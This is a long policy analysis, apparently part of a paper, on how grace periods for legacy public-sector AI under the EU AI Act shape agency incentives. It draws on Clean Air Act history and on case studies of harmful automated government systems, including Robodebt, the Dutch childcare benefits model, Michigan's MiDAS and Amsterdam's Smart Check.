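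German regulators still have other powers. They can inspect an office on site, get remote access to its system and order it to correct a violation. Staff who report a violation also have whistleblower protection. If agencies respond to formal action as the wastewater plants did, these measures may be enough. But regulators have to use their powers, and German law gives some regulators little independence from the bodies they supervise. Each German state, for example, supervises the AI that its own authorities use in schools. For AI used in policing, border control and justice, the law creates a separate chamber that takes no instructions from ministers, which suggests that legislators saw the problem.

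Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that supervise the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that by 17 June 2026 nine of the 27 had named both kinds of authority the Act requires, twelve had got part of the way, and six had named neither, leaving nobody to enforce the rules in those countries. Two-thirds of governments had therefore still not complied more than ten months after their own deadline. All 27 had by then listed the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which the Act also requires. This took little work because most of those bodies already existed, so it is what the model would predict when D is small.

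### Old plants and old models

Exempting old systems gives their owners a reason to keep them. The clearest evidence comes from the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set emission limits for new power plants and left most existing ones alone. Legislators expected the old plants to wear out and close. But because new plants needed expensive pollution controls, many owners kept repairing plants from the 1950s and 1960s for decades. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) estimated in *Differential Environmental Regulation* that the stricter rules for new plants made the equipment of American power companies about three years older on average. They didn't find a clear rise in emissions as a result.

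The people and payments an AI model scores change over time, so a model trained on claims from 2022 may make more mistakes in 2029 even if nobody has altered it.

Nobody has yet shown that exempting old models from an AI law keeps them in use longer. Agencies keep software for decades even without an exemption, so a researcher would have to show that they keep exempt models longer than they otherwise would. It is still fairly safe to predict this effect, because the exemption makes an old model cheaper relative to a new one. In the EU, the 2030 end date limits the effect for public bodies, but banks have no end date.

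Owners of exempt systems also have a reason not to improve them. In 1977 Congress required old plants to get a permit, as new ones did, if they made a major change that raised their emissions. Utilities then argued that big rebuilding jobs were only routine maintenance. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency accused several of them, including the government's own Tennessee Valley Authority, of dodging the rule this way. The Authority fought the case and settled only in 2011, agreeing to close 18 coal units and spend billions of dollars on pollution controls.

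*The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) found that the permit rule led factories in New York State to make fewer modifications and did little to speed up the closure of old, dirty plants. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found some evidence that coal plants at greater risk of enforcement cut their capital spending, though their fuel efficiency and emissions didn't change noticeably. The studies show that owners hold back on investing in their plants, but it is much less clear how much harm this does.

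A welfare office could make the same calculation. Suppose that retraining its model would save it €40,000 a year in appeals and corrections, but would count as a significant change and bring in full compliance at €60,000 a year. The office is €20,000 a year better off if it leaves the model alone. From August 2030 it has to pay the €60,000 whether or not it retrains, so retraining would then save it money. If legislators moved the end date to 2032, it would wait two more years to retrain. The office's calculation leaves out the money that claimants lose through wrong decisions in the meantime.

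This is the strongest objection to a long grace period that ends with any significant change, because it penalises the repairs the law is meant to bring about. Removing that condition would remove the penalty, but it would also let an agency rebuild a system without meeting the rules, as with the EU's border databases. Canada's approach, which lists the kinds of change that don't count as significant, is a sensible compromise if the list includes corrections of known errors.

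For AI, this too is an inference. The closest documented behaviour is in the US, where agencies moved systems back to "pilot" or out of the high-impact category. That shows officials paying close attention to a rule's boundaries, but not that anyone has put off a repair.

### Buying before the cut-off

When a rule exempts equipment already in use, buyers have a reason to buy before it takes effect. Stricter American emission standards for heavy truck engines took effect in 2007 and made new trucks more expensive. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) found that truck sales jumped in the months before and slumped afterwards. Most of the early buyers would have bought a truck later anyway, so the rush had a limited effect on the total number of trucks with the older engines.

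Private buyers of AI have a stronger incentive to buy early than truck buyers do, because a truck eventually wears out and the AI buyers' exemption has no end date. A public office gains much less, and procurement law makes it hard to start a purchase in a hurry. The more likely problem is that an office rushes a purchase already under way. If a supplier is due to deliver in January 2028 but offers to go live in November 2027, before testing is complete, the office can avoid all the high-risk duties until August 2030 by accepting.

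Critics of the Omnibus predicted a rush of this kind, but it remains a prediction. It may be hard to spot, because exempt systems apparently don't have to appear in the EU's database of high-risk systems, so nobody could count how many went live in the last weeks before the deadline. The American immigration officers' new tools are a similar, documented case, but they never qualified for extra time as old systems.

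### Expecting the next extension

A postponement also changes how agencies treat the next deadline. In the model, an organisation that expects legislators to move the date discounts the whole cost of violating. If the bank in the invented example thinks there is an even chance of another postponement, its expected cost of violating falls from €640,000 to €320,000. This is less than the €420,000 cost of complying, so even the bank stops preparing.

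Public bodies have seen deadlines move before. In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which set security standards for state-issued driving licences, with a first deadline in May 2008. After repeated extensions, airports began to enforce the standards in May 2025. Some states objected to the law's cost and its effect on privacy, and would have resisted it even without the extensions. But a state that did little in 2008 faced almost no consequences, while the states that acted early had spent money that the others kept.

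The American and European extensions for AI are documented, but their effect on agencies' expectations is a guess, because no published survey covers whether agencies expect another delay. If Raposo is right that the 2026 changes to the AI Act were more cosmetic than real, operators have the same reason to ask for another extension.

Konisky and Teodoro's account of political appeals also applies to grace periods. An agency has to seek relief from a fine on its own, but it can join every ministry and town in the country in asking for a later deadline. Legislators may find such a request easy to grant because no single agency has to admit that it is behind. If the deadline moves, managers who spent money to be ready on time will find it harder to get more for the next one.

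## What delay cost in four public algorithm cases

When legislators give an agency more time to fix a system, the people it makes decisions about live with its mistakes for longer. Nobody can measure that harm for the AI Act yet, because its high-risk rules haven't started. But governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each kept running a faulty automated system after being warned about it, and inquiries, courts and regulators later counted much of the damage. Although none of the three had a legal grace period, the time between the warning and the day the agency stopped using the system gives a rough idea of how much harm a month of delay can do. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested a welfare model before relying on it, and then dropped it.

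### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government used a largely automated process, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people who seemed to have earned more than they had reported. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the fortnights of the year (or of the period the employer had given) and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, the department asked for an explanation. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't prove what they had earned, the department issued a debt.

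The fault lay in averaging annual income across fortnights, because Australian benefits depend on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the department would conclude that she had hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, it would claim A$200 from her for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600, although she owed nothing.

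Before Robodebt, the department had used the same tax data only as a reason to look at a file. Staff checked about 20,000 files a year and contacted employers if they had to. Robodebt started with a plan for 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years. It put the burden of proof on recipients, although the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. These details come from the overview by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, as reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

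The timeline below also draws on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people the Royal Commission referred to it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The department compares averaged debts with debts that staff worked out by hand; just over 95% differ |
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which is responsible for benefits policy, warn that averaging may not fit the law |
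| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves the scheme from a paper that doesn't mention averaging |
| May–June 2015 | In a pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% don't respond |
| July 2015 | Staff begin using averaging on a large scale, by hand |
| September 2016 | The online system goes from about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week |
| January 2017 | The online system has produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, and newspapers are full of complaints |
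| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is not enough evidence for a debt |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concludes that the system follows the law |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible; nobody acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same conclusion |
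| 19 November 2019 | The minister announces that averaging alone will no longer create debts |

The first warning therefore came before the first debt. LSJ, an Australian law magazine, dates the legal advice to November 2014 and reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that it reached Human Services at the time. Social Services did raise its objections directly in January 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the Cabinet paper was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both acts corrupt conduct but concluded there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal case.

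According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. The 433,000 include some people who did owe money once staff recalculated their debts properly. The Australian magazine Eureka Street gives a figure of 526,000, but that may include people whose debts didn't rest on income averaging, so the judgment's figure is the better measure of this fault.

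In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. It also settled a class action, which paid group members about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Documents from the Royal Commission then gave claimants grounds to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Most people who paid a wrongful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died, if the debt contributed to the death. Beach expects the last individual payments in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped.

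Ministers had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the former minister quotes the Royal Commission's estimate that running and ending the scheme cost A$971 million. Eureka Street gives a net cost of A$565 million, which implies about A$406 million in genuine savings. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost above A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes money the government was never entitled to.

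### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office helps parents pay for childcare. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. From 2013 the office used a model trained on past applications to score new applications and changes for risk, and officials examined the riskiest ones by hand.

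Until 2018, the model used a discriminatory input, which was whether an applicant was Dutch. It also used how long a person had held a citizen service number, which is a short time for recent immigrants. Deleting the nationality field alone would have left this partial substitute in the model.

A high score led only to a check, but what could follow ruined families. If a parent couldn't document part of the childcare costs, the office often reclaimed the entire benefit for the year, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. It also refused payment plans to many parents it accused of deliberate abuse. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies on suspicion of fraud and stopped payments to their customers. Those investigations didn't depend on the model, so the algorithm did not cause the whole scandal.

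Complaints had started by 2016. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that year that the tax authority kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents lost their childcare benefit, almost all of them of foreign descent. In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax authority wrote that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers didn't follow the advice. The data protection authority received a tip about dual nationality in April 2017 and published its findings on 16 July 2020, 39 months later. Its chair blamed part of the delay on the tax authority, which had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens.

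It's hard to give one date for the stop. The office removed nationality from the model in 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, gave up the strict reading of the law that had supported full repayment. The office switched the model off in 2020. That December, a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

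The privacy law in force at the time already required an assessment of how the model could affect people. The office's management adopted that assessment in March 2021, after it had stopped using the model.

The state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000. Compensation will cost billions of euros in total. After acting on the 2017 tip, the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. There is still no similar count of people harmed by the model. A later official investigation left it to politicians to decide whether people the model had singled out should get separate compensation.

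### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched to a new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It compared what unemployed people reported with what employers reported, and where the two didn't match, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any staff member looking at the case. According to Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site, MiDAS was "designed to operate without human oversight".

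MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over all the weeks of a quarter, so somebody who had worked for four weeks and then claimed benefits could appear to have worked throughout. The system then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant had stopped using. Anybody who didn't answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding. The state then demanded the benefit back with a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

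A group of claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that August. Claimants' lawyers had probably warned the agency before the lawsuit. After stopping the automatic findings, the agency began reviewing its past decisions. In May 2017 it was partway through about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

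The agency's review found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. That comes to about 44,000 mistaken findings, which fits Bridge Michigan's figure of 40,000 people with valid claims.

Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's highest court confirmed that claimants could sue the state for damages, and Michigan settled a class action for $20 million that autumn.

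Michigan took far longer to replace the software than to stop the automatic findings. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described MiDAS as an antiquated system that the agency was going to replace. The replacement contract was worth $78 million, and the work would take two years. If the agency had waited for the new system before ending automatic accusations, they would have continued for about another decade.

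Michigan also made the opposite mistake, which shows that removing even a flawed check can be costly. According to a state audit reported by Bridge Michigan, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, and fraudsters took advantage.

### People harmed per month

Only Robodebt has a count from partway through, taken in January 2017. For the other two, the best available method is to divide the total by the number of months the practice lasted and assume it harmed people at a steady pace.

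| Case | From warning to stop | Months | People harmed per month | People harmed after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, from the first legal advice | November 2014 to November 2019 | 60 | 7,200 | 433,000 |
| Robodebt, from the public outcry | January 2017 to November 2019 | 34 | Up to 9,900 | Up to 334,000 |
| Michigan | April to August 2015 | 4 | About 2,000 | About 8,000 |
| Netherlands | April 2017 to October 2019 | 30 | About 220 | About 6,700 |

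The first row understates Robodebt's pace because there were no debts in the first eight months. Measured from July 2015, when averaging began on a large scale, the pace was about 8,200 people and A$14 million in wrongful collections a month. The second row is an upper limit because the January 2017 count of 99,404 people includes only those in the online system, not those whose debts staff had calculated by hand. The department also paused parts of the scheme in 2017, so it must have moved faster than the average at other times.

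The Dutch figure is the least reliable. It is 40,000 parents divided by the almost 15 years that the compensation scheme covers, although enforcement was strictest in a few of those years. It also includes parents whom the model never flagged. The harm to each family was much greater than in Australia, so a smaller number doesn't mean the scandal was less serious.

These periods are close in length to the grace periods in the AI Act. Robodebt ran for 34 months after newspapers had widely reported its problems, two months longer than the EU's grace period for public legacy systems. Michigan's automatic fraud findings, made by its MiDAS system, lasted 22 months. In the EU, a similar legacy system could harm 44,000 people and be shut down before the Act required the office using it to test it. Other laws would apply to that office in the meantime, but other laws also applied to all three of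 these agencies, and the agencies broke them.

### Which duties would have caught the faults

The table lists each fault alongside the duties that AI laws postpone for legacy systems. It also includes appeals, which ordinary administrative law already provides, because governments often cite them as the remaining protection.

| Duty | Robodebt | Dutch benefits model | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | The department ran the test, got a terrible result and went ahead | Comparing scores by nationality would probably have exposed the bias | Checking a few dozen findings by hand would have exposed the fault |
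| Human review | Staff used the same averaging method | Officials already reviewed the flagged files | The error rate was 44% instead of 85% |
| Notice | Letters went to old addresses and didn't explain the calculation | Parents didn't learn why the office had picked them | Questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer used |
| Appeal | The department lost cases and carried on | The courts supported full repayment until October 2019 | Appeals could undo single findings, after the accusation |
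| Monitoring | The 60% who didn't respond in the pilot were a clear signal | Results by group would have shown a pattern | A sample each month would have shown the error rate |

Testing would have helped most, and it takes little work to find faults this large. If a Michigan official had picked 20 of the automatic fraud findings at random and checked each one properly, the chance of at least half looking correct would have been about one in 4,000, because 85% of the findings were wrong. The official could have done this in a week without a European standard, new software or a specialist, so it's hard to justify giving anyone 32 months to do it.

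Robodebt shows why a duty to test should include a duty to disclose the results. The department had tested averaging and knew in 2014 that it gave a different answer more than 95% of the time, so a rule requiring only a test would have changed nothing. A rule requiring it to publish the result or send it to a regulator might have made a difference. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made similar recommendations. It said agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts and give people a clear way to seek review, and that the government should consider a body with the power to audit such systems.

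Human review helped less than one might hope. In Michigan, the error rate was about half as high where staff had a role, which suggests that review helped a great deal, although staff may have dealt with easier or harder cases. Even with staff involved, the error rate was 44%, which is far too high for accusations of fraud. In Australia, staff applied averaging by hand for a year before the online system arrived, and in 2017 the department added a manual step before the calculation. The debts were still unlawful because the formula itself was wrong. In the Netherlands, officials saw every flagged file, but the law as they understood it required them to reclaim everything.

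Notice could have helped far more people if it had reached them and told them something useful. The Australian letters deliberately left out the phone number of the team responsible so that people would go online. The online system asked people to confirm their annual income without warning them that their answer would create a debt, and many confirmed it because the figure was right. The bare notice that the AI Act requires wouldn't have saved the woman with the A$2,600 debt. She needed to know that the department had spread her wages over months when she had none, so that she could send in a bank statement.

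Appeals helped some individuals. Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the department corrected only the individual cases, ignored the reasoning and avoided an appeal that might have produced a binding ruling. The first-tier decisions weren't public, so other claimants' lawyers couldn't cite them. Appeals can protect people during a grace period only if somebody tracks the results and the agency has to act on the patterns they reveal.

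None of these duties would have prevented some of the harm. Dutch parents lost a whole year's benefit because of how officials and judges read the law on repayment, and Michigan's lawmakers had set the penalty at four times the overpayment. A perfectly tested model would have applied the same penalties to fewer people. Testing for bias also wouldn't have shown whether Australia's use of averaging was lawful. That required a lawyer, and one in Australia saw the problem in 2014.

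### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2021, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model meant to pick out social assistance applications that deserved a closer look before the city paid. According to the city's entry in the national algorithm register, the model was trained on historical data and used 15 data points per application, and an employee checked each result. The entry also reports an analysis of bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

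The city followed most expert advice on such systems. It left nationality and gender out of the inputs, consulted a council of welfare recipients (who opposed the project) and paid outside experts to review the work. In tests on past cases, the first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers reweighted the training data to correct this, and the revised model looked much fairer in testing.

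The city then tested the system on about 1,600 live applications over three months in 2023. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported a joint investigation of the project by three news organisations, reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including against women. MIT Technology Review, one of the three, describes the system as "still not fair and effective". The system did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city dropped it at the end of 2023.

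Amsterdam's case is a success compared with the other three. Tests on old data caught one bias, and the live pilot caught problems those tests had missed, so the city needed both. Running a model over last year's files is a risky way to meet a testing duty, because Amsterdam's model passed roughly that test and then failed in use.

The assessment cost about half a million euros and took two to three years of work. The money is around a thousandth of what the Royal Commission estimated Robodebt had cost to run and wind up, although Robodebt covered a whole country. A city of more than 900,000 people can afford that, but a town with 300 employees can't, even with a longer grace period. A supplier that sells the same model to a hundred towns could do most of the testing once, but each town would still need to check how the model behaves with its own applicants.

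Careful testing took Amsterdam about as long as the EU's 32 months, which supports the claim that agencies can't do it in a few weeks. But the city exposed applicants to the model for only three of those months. Testing a new system delays a possible benefit, but when an office spends as long testing a system already in use, any harm continues throughout unless the office suspends the system or adds a check in the meantime.

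Checks for gross errors and checks for subtle ones therefore need different deadlines. Checking a small sample by hand is enough to show that most of a system's accusations are false, but showing that a model is wrong somewhat more often about women than about men takes hundreds or thousands of cases. A law could require the small sample at once and allow two years for the full study.

After Amsterdam dropped its Smart Check model, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate in welfare checks. That didn't make the checks fair, because people have biases too. Supporters of the model could fairly say that the city held it to a stricter standard than it has ever applied to its staff.

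### How far the cases apply to AI laws

Robodebt, the most famous of these failures, might not count as AI. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt divided a number by 26, and MiDAS also worked largely by fixed rules. If an EU welfare office ran either system today, the Act would probably never apply to it, whether in 2027, 2030 or later. Canada's broader directive on automated decisions would cover both.

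That leaves the Dutch model as the only clear example of a high-risk AI system under the EU's definition, and it is also the case where the algorithm's share of the damage is least certain. Anyone who cites Robodebt against a long grace period should acknowledge that it isn't a clear example. Robodebt still shows how long a government can keep making wrong automated decisions and how quickly the numbers grow, but it doesn't show that an earlier date in the AI Act would have helped. A city could also avoid the Act by choosing crude rules over a learned model, and it might well end up with a worse system.

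The selection is also lopsided, because these three cases became famous for going badly wrong, and no government has published a comparable study of an ordinary scoring model that worked reasonably well for ten years. The Dutch and American counts of government AI don't show what share of the systems harm people, or how badly. The monthly figures therefore measure the cost of severe failures. Estimating the average cost of a month of delay would require knowing how common such failures are among the legacy systems that an extra year would shelter. Three cases are too few to show that, and adding more cases picked by reporters wouldn't help, because the selection would still be skewed.

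Technical checks would also have solved only part of the problem. In Australia, the obstacle was that senior people didn't want to know the answer. A minister had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", the budget already counted on the savings, and the Royal Commission found that officials went to great lengths to please ministers. Its overview concludes that by the beginning of 2017 the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically. Instead, ministers attacked the scheme's critics in the media. Officials who will mislead an Ombudsman would presumably also mislead in an impact assessment. The Dutch tax authority didn't finish its impact assessment until the model was no longer in use.

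This weakens the claim that an earlier deadline would have prevented these scandals, since a determined department can satisfy a paperwork requirement whenever it takes effect. It also weakens the argument for giving agencies more time, because none of the three agencies needed years of engineering to stop. Australia ended averaging with a ministerial announcement, and Michigan switched off the automatic findings within four months of the lawsuit. In each country the decisive change came after someone had taken the government to court. Australia's department gave way when it was about to lose a case brought by a single claimant over a debt it could no longer defend.

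## Whether government use of AI carries higher stakes than private use

Scandals such as Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair are poor evidence that AI is more dangerous in government hands than in private ones. Parliaments and public inquiries examine governments much more thoroughly than anybody examines companies, so the number of public scandals doesn't show who does more damage. EU legislators seem to have thought government use was more dangerous when they set a deadline for older public systems to comply but none for older private ones. The reasons for that belief are better evidence than the scandals, and several of them apply just as well to large companies.

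### Going to another provider

A claimant whose welfare office gets a score wrong can't apply to a second welfare office, while a rejected job applicant can try another employer. But trying elsewhere helps only if the next organisation decides differently. Suppose ten employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. If the ten tools are unrelated, all ten employers will reject a good applicant about once in ten million times. If they all use the same tool and it treats the same résumé the same way, all ten will reject a good applicant one time in five.

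Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use to screen applicants, discriminates by race, age and disability. He sued in February 2023 after rejections from more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools, according to HR Dive (2026). In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. The judge ruled in March 2026 that American age discrimination law protects job applicants in such cases. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that a June ruling let claims under California law go ahead.

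No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's latest defence, filed in November. Workday argues that each employer enables and configures the features, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs got the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that is right, the tool may have had little to do with most of the rejections. The judge will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 on whether the applicants can sue as a group.

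Lack of alternatives is a stronger reason for concern about government use of AI than about private use. The law makes the welfare office the only source of housing support, so nobody has to prove that a market is concentrated, as they would with private companies. But this reason applies only to things that the state alone provides. Someone rejected for a gardening job at a town hall can apply to private employers.

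### Force and the burden of going to court

Police forces and shops have both used facial recognition, so the consequences of their mistakes can be compared fairly directly. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a thief on security footage, and held him for about 30 hours. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. The Federal Trade Commission, which announced a five-year ban on the company's use of the technology in December 2023, said that staff acting on false matches followed customers, accused them of theft and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid's staff harmed customers, but they had to call the police to have anyone jailed.

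The state also has an advantage in collecting money. If a German authority decides that somebody owes it money, it can enforce its own decision. Someone who doesn't object within a month usually has to pay even if the decision was wrong, and an objection doesn't normally stop the collection of taxes and other public charges. A private creditor can also win by default, through a simplified court procedure, if the debtor doesn't respond. But an objection ends that procedure, and the creditor then has to sue and prove the debt.

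Under what lawyers call the presumption of validity, an official decision counts as lawful until someone gets it overturned. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS depended on something like this presumption, because an agency that had to prove each debt in court could hardly have accused thousands of people.

The presumption matters less when the decision is a refusal, since a private refusal also takes effect at once. Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a poor tenant's rent. A score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, counted against her application, and the managing agent told her that it took no appeals and couldn't override the result. Louis and others sued in May 2022, arguing that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it gave too much weight to credit history and ignored the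 income that vouchers guarantee to landlords. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement, which a judge approved in November 2024, bars SafeRent from scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts have validated the model.

Louis was in a worse position than someone refused by a European welfare office, who can usually appeal. Private organizations can refuse people just as the state can, but the state has a special power to take things from people without going to court first.

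### Poverty and scale

Welfare offices are meant to serve poor people, and a wrong decision hurts more when somebody has no savings. But most government work isn't welfare. A tax ministry's model for auditing large companies affects hardly any poor people, while the settlement by SafeRent, a private tenant-screening company, concerned only tenants who had qualified for help with the rent. Payday lenders and landlords of cheap housing also choose mostly among people with little money. If poverty is the concern, legal requirements should depend on who the system scores, whether or not a government uses it.

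Scale is an even weaker reason for treating public bodies as a group. A national benefits agency can repeat one error across a country, as Australia's did with Robodebt. But Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and in 2025 it told a court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through it during the period at issue in the case. Most public authorities are local. A fault in one small town's model might affect a few hundred households, and under the AI Act the town's grace period has an end date, while that of a software company with customers in every member state may not.

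### The argument from function

Critics of a separate public timetable can make a good case from these examples. A person who needs a home, a job or medical care has the same interest in a correct decision whoever makes it, and loses as much from a wrong one. On this view, the law should sort AI systems by what they decide, because sorting by ownership would put the town hall's résumé tool in a different category from the insurer's.

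Supporters of stricter rules for the state reply that, whatever the size of the harm, a government owes people an explanation that a landlord might not. A company offers or refuses a contract, but a government claims a right to be obeyed, and it acts in the name of the people it decides about and with their money. I find this persuasive as an argument for notice, reasons and public lists of the AI systems in use, but much weaker as an argument that a welfare office should have to rebuild its model sooner than a bank.

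### Private companies doing public work

The line between public and private use is hardest to draw where governments pay companies to run their services. More than half of people on Medicare, the American health programme for older people, now belong to private Medicare Advantage plans that the federal government funds. UnitedHealth runs the largest of these plans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a model called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need nursing-facility care after leaving hospital.

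The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used AI predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment, according to Georgetown Law's docket. The family of Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had broken a leg and an ankle, says it then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for care. Members can change plans, but a patient may get only two days' notice that payment is ending, and no new plan starts that quickly.

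The central question is how far staff could depart from the model. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats a report by the health news site STAT that managers wanted rehabilitation stays to come within 1% of the projected number of days. If that target applied to each patient, staff would have less than five hours of discretion on a 20-day projection, but they would have more if it applied to an average across many patients. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool only helps to plan care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

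The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suspicious, but the company's other policies may have changed at the same time. The judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents about the model from 2017 onwards, including those on how it works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code or data.

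Because Medicare is a federal programme, federal law displaced several of the patients' state-law claims. The main surviving claim is a contract claim, which rests on UnitedHealth's statement to members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Without that statement, the patients might have had little left to sue over. They would also struggle to bring a constitutional claim, because in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) the US Supreme Court held that private nursing homes weren't acting for the state when they moved patients to less intensive care, even though the state paid the medical costs of more than 90% of those patients.

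In 2007 Britain's highest court held that a private care home didn't owe human rights duties to a resident whose place the council paid for. Parliament changed the law the following year so that such homes did. It kept the general rule that a private body counts as public when it performs public functions, and named publicly arranged residential care as one of those functions. That seems the right approach for AI too, because otherwise a government can remove people's protection by contracting out a service.

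### Whether the state is already more tightly bound

Supporters of longer grace periods for governments can argue that the state is already subject to constitutional rights, judicial review and freedom of information laws, most of which don't bind companies. Court cases about public algorithms lend this argument considerable support.

Houston's public school district used a private company's statistical model to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and relied on the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The scores also depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's data would have meant rerunning the analysis for everybody, which the district didn't do. In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take a due process claim to trial, because the Constitution doesn't allow the state to take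 away a person's job without a fair chance to contest the grounds. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently verify. A private school could have used the same model to dismiss teachers without facing a due process claim.

The Dutch state lost a similar argument over SyRI, a system that combined up to 17 categories of personal data, such as tax, debt, housing and benefit records, to flag people for possible fraud. Civil society groups sued in March 2018. The state wouldn't disclose the risk model even to the judges, saying fraudsters could exploit it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI, which had been in force for six years, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The court also noted that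 the authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods, which created a risk of bias. The state didn't appeal.

In January 2016, Arkansas's human services department replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. It later emerged that a software vendor had handled cerebral palsy and diabetes wrongly, which affected hundreds of people. Patients sued in state court in early 2017, and a judge quickly stopped the cuts for those who had sued. Everyone else waited until May 2018, when the judge threw out the rule because the department hadn't given the public proper notice of the change.

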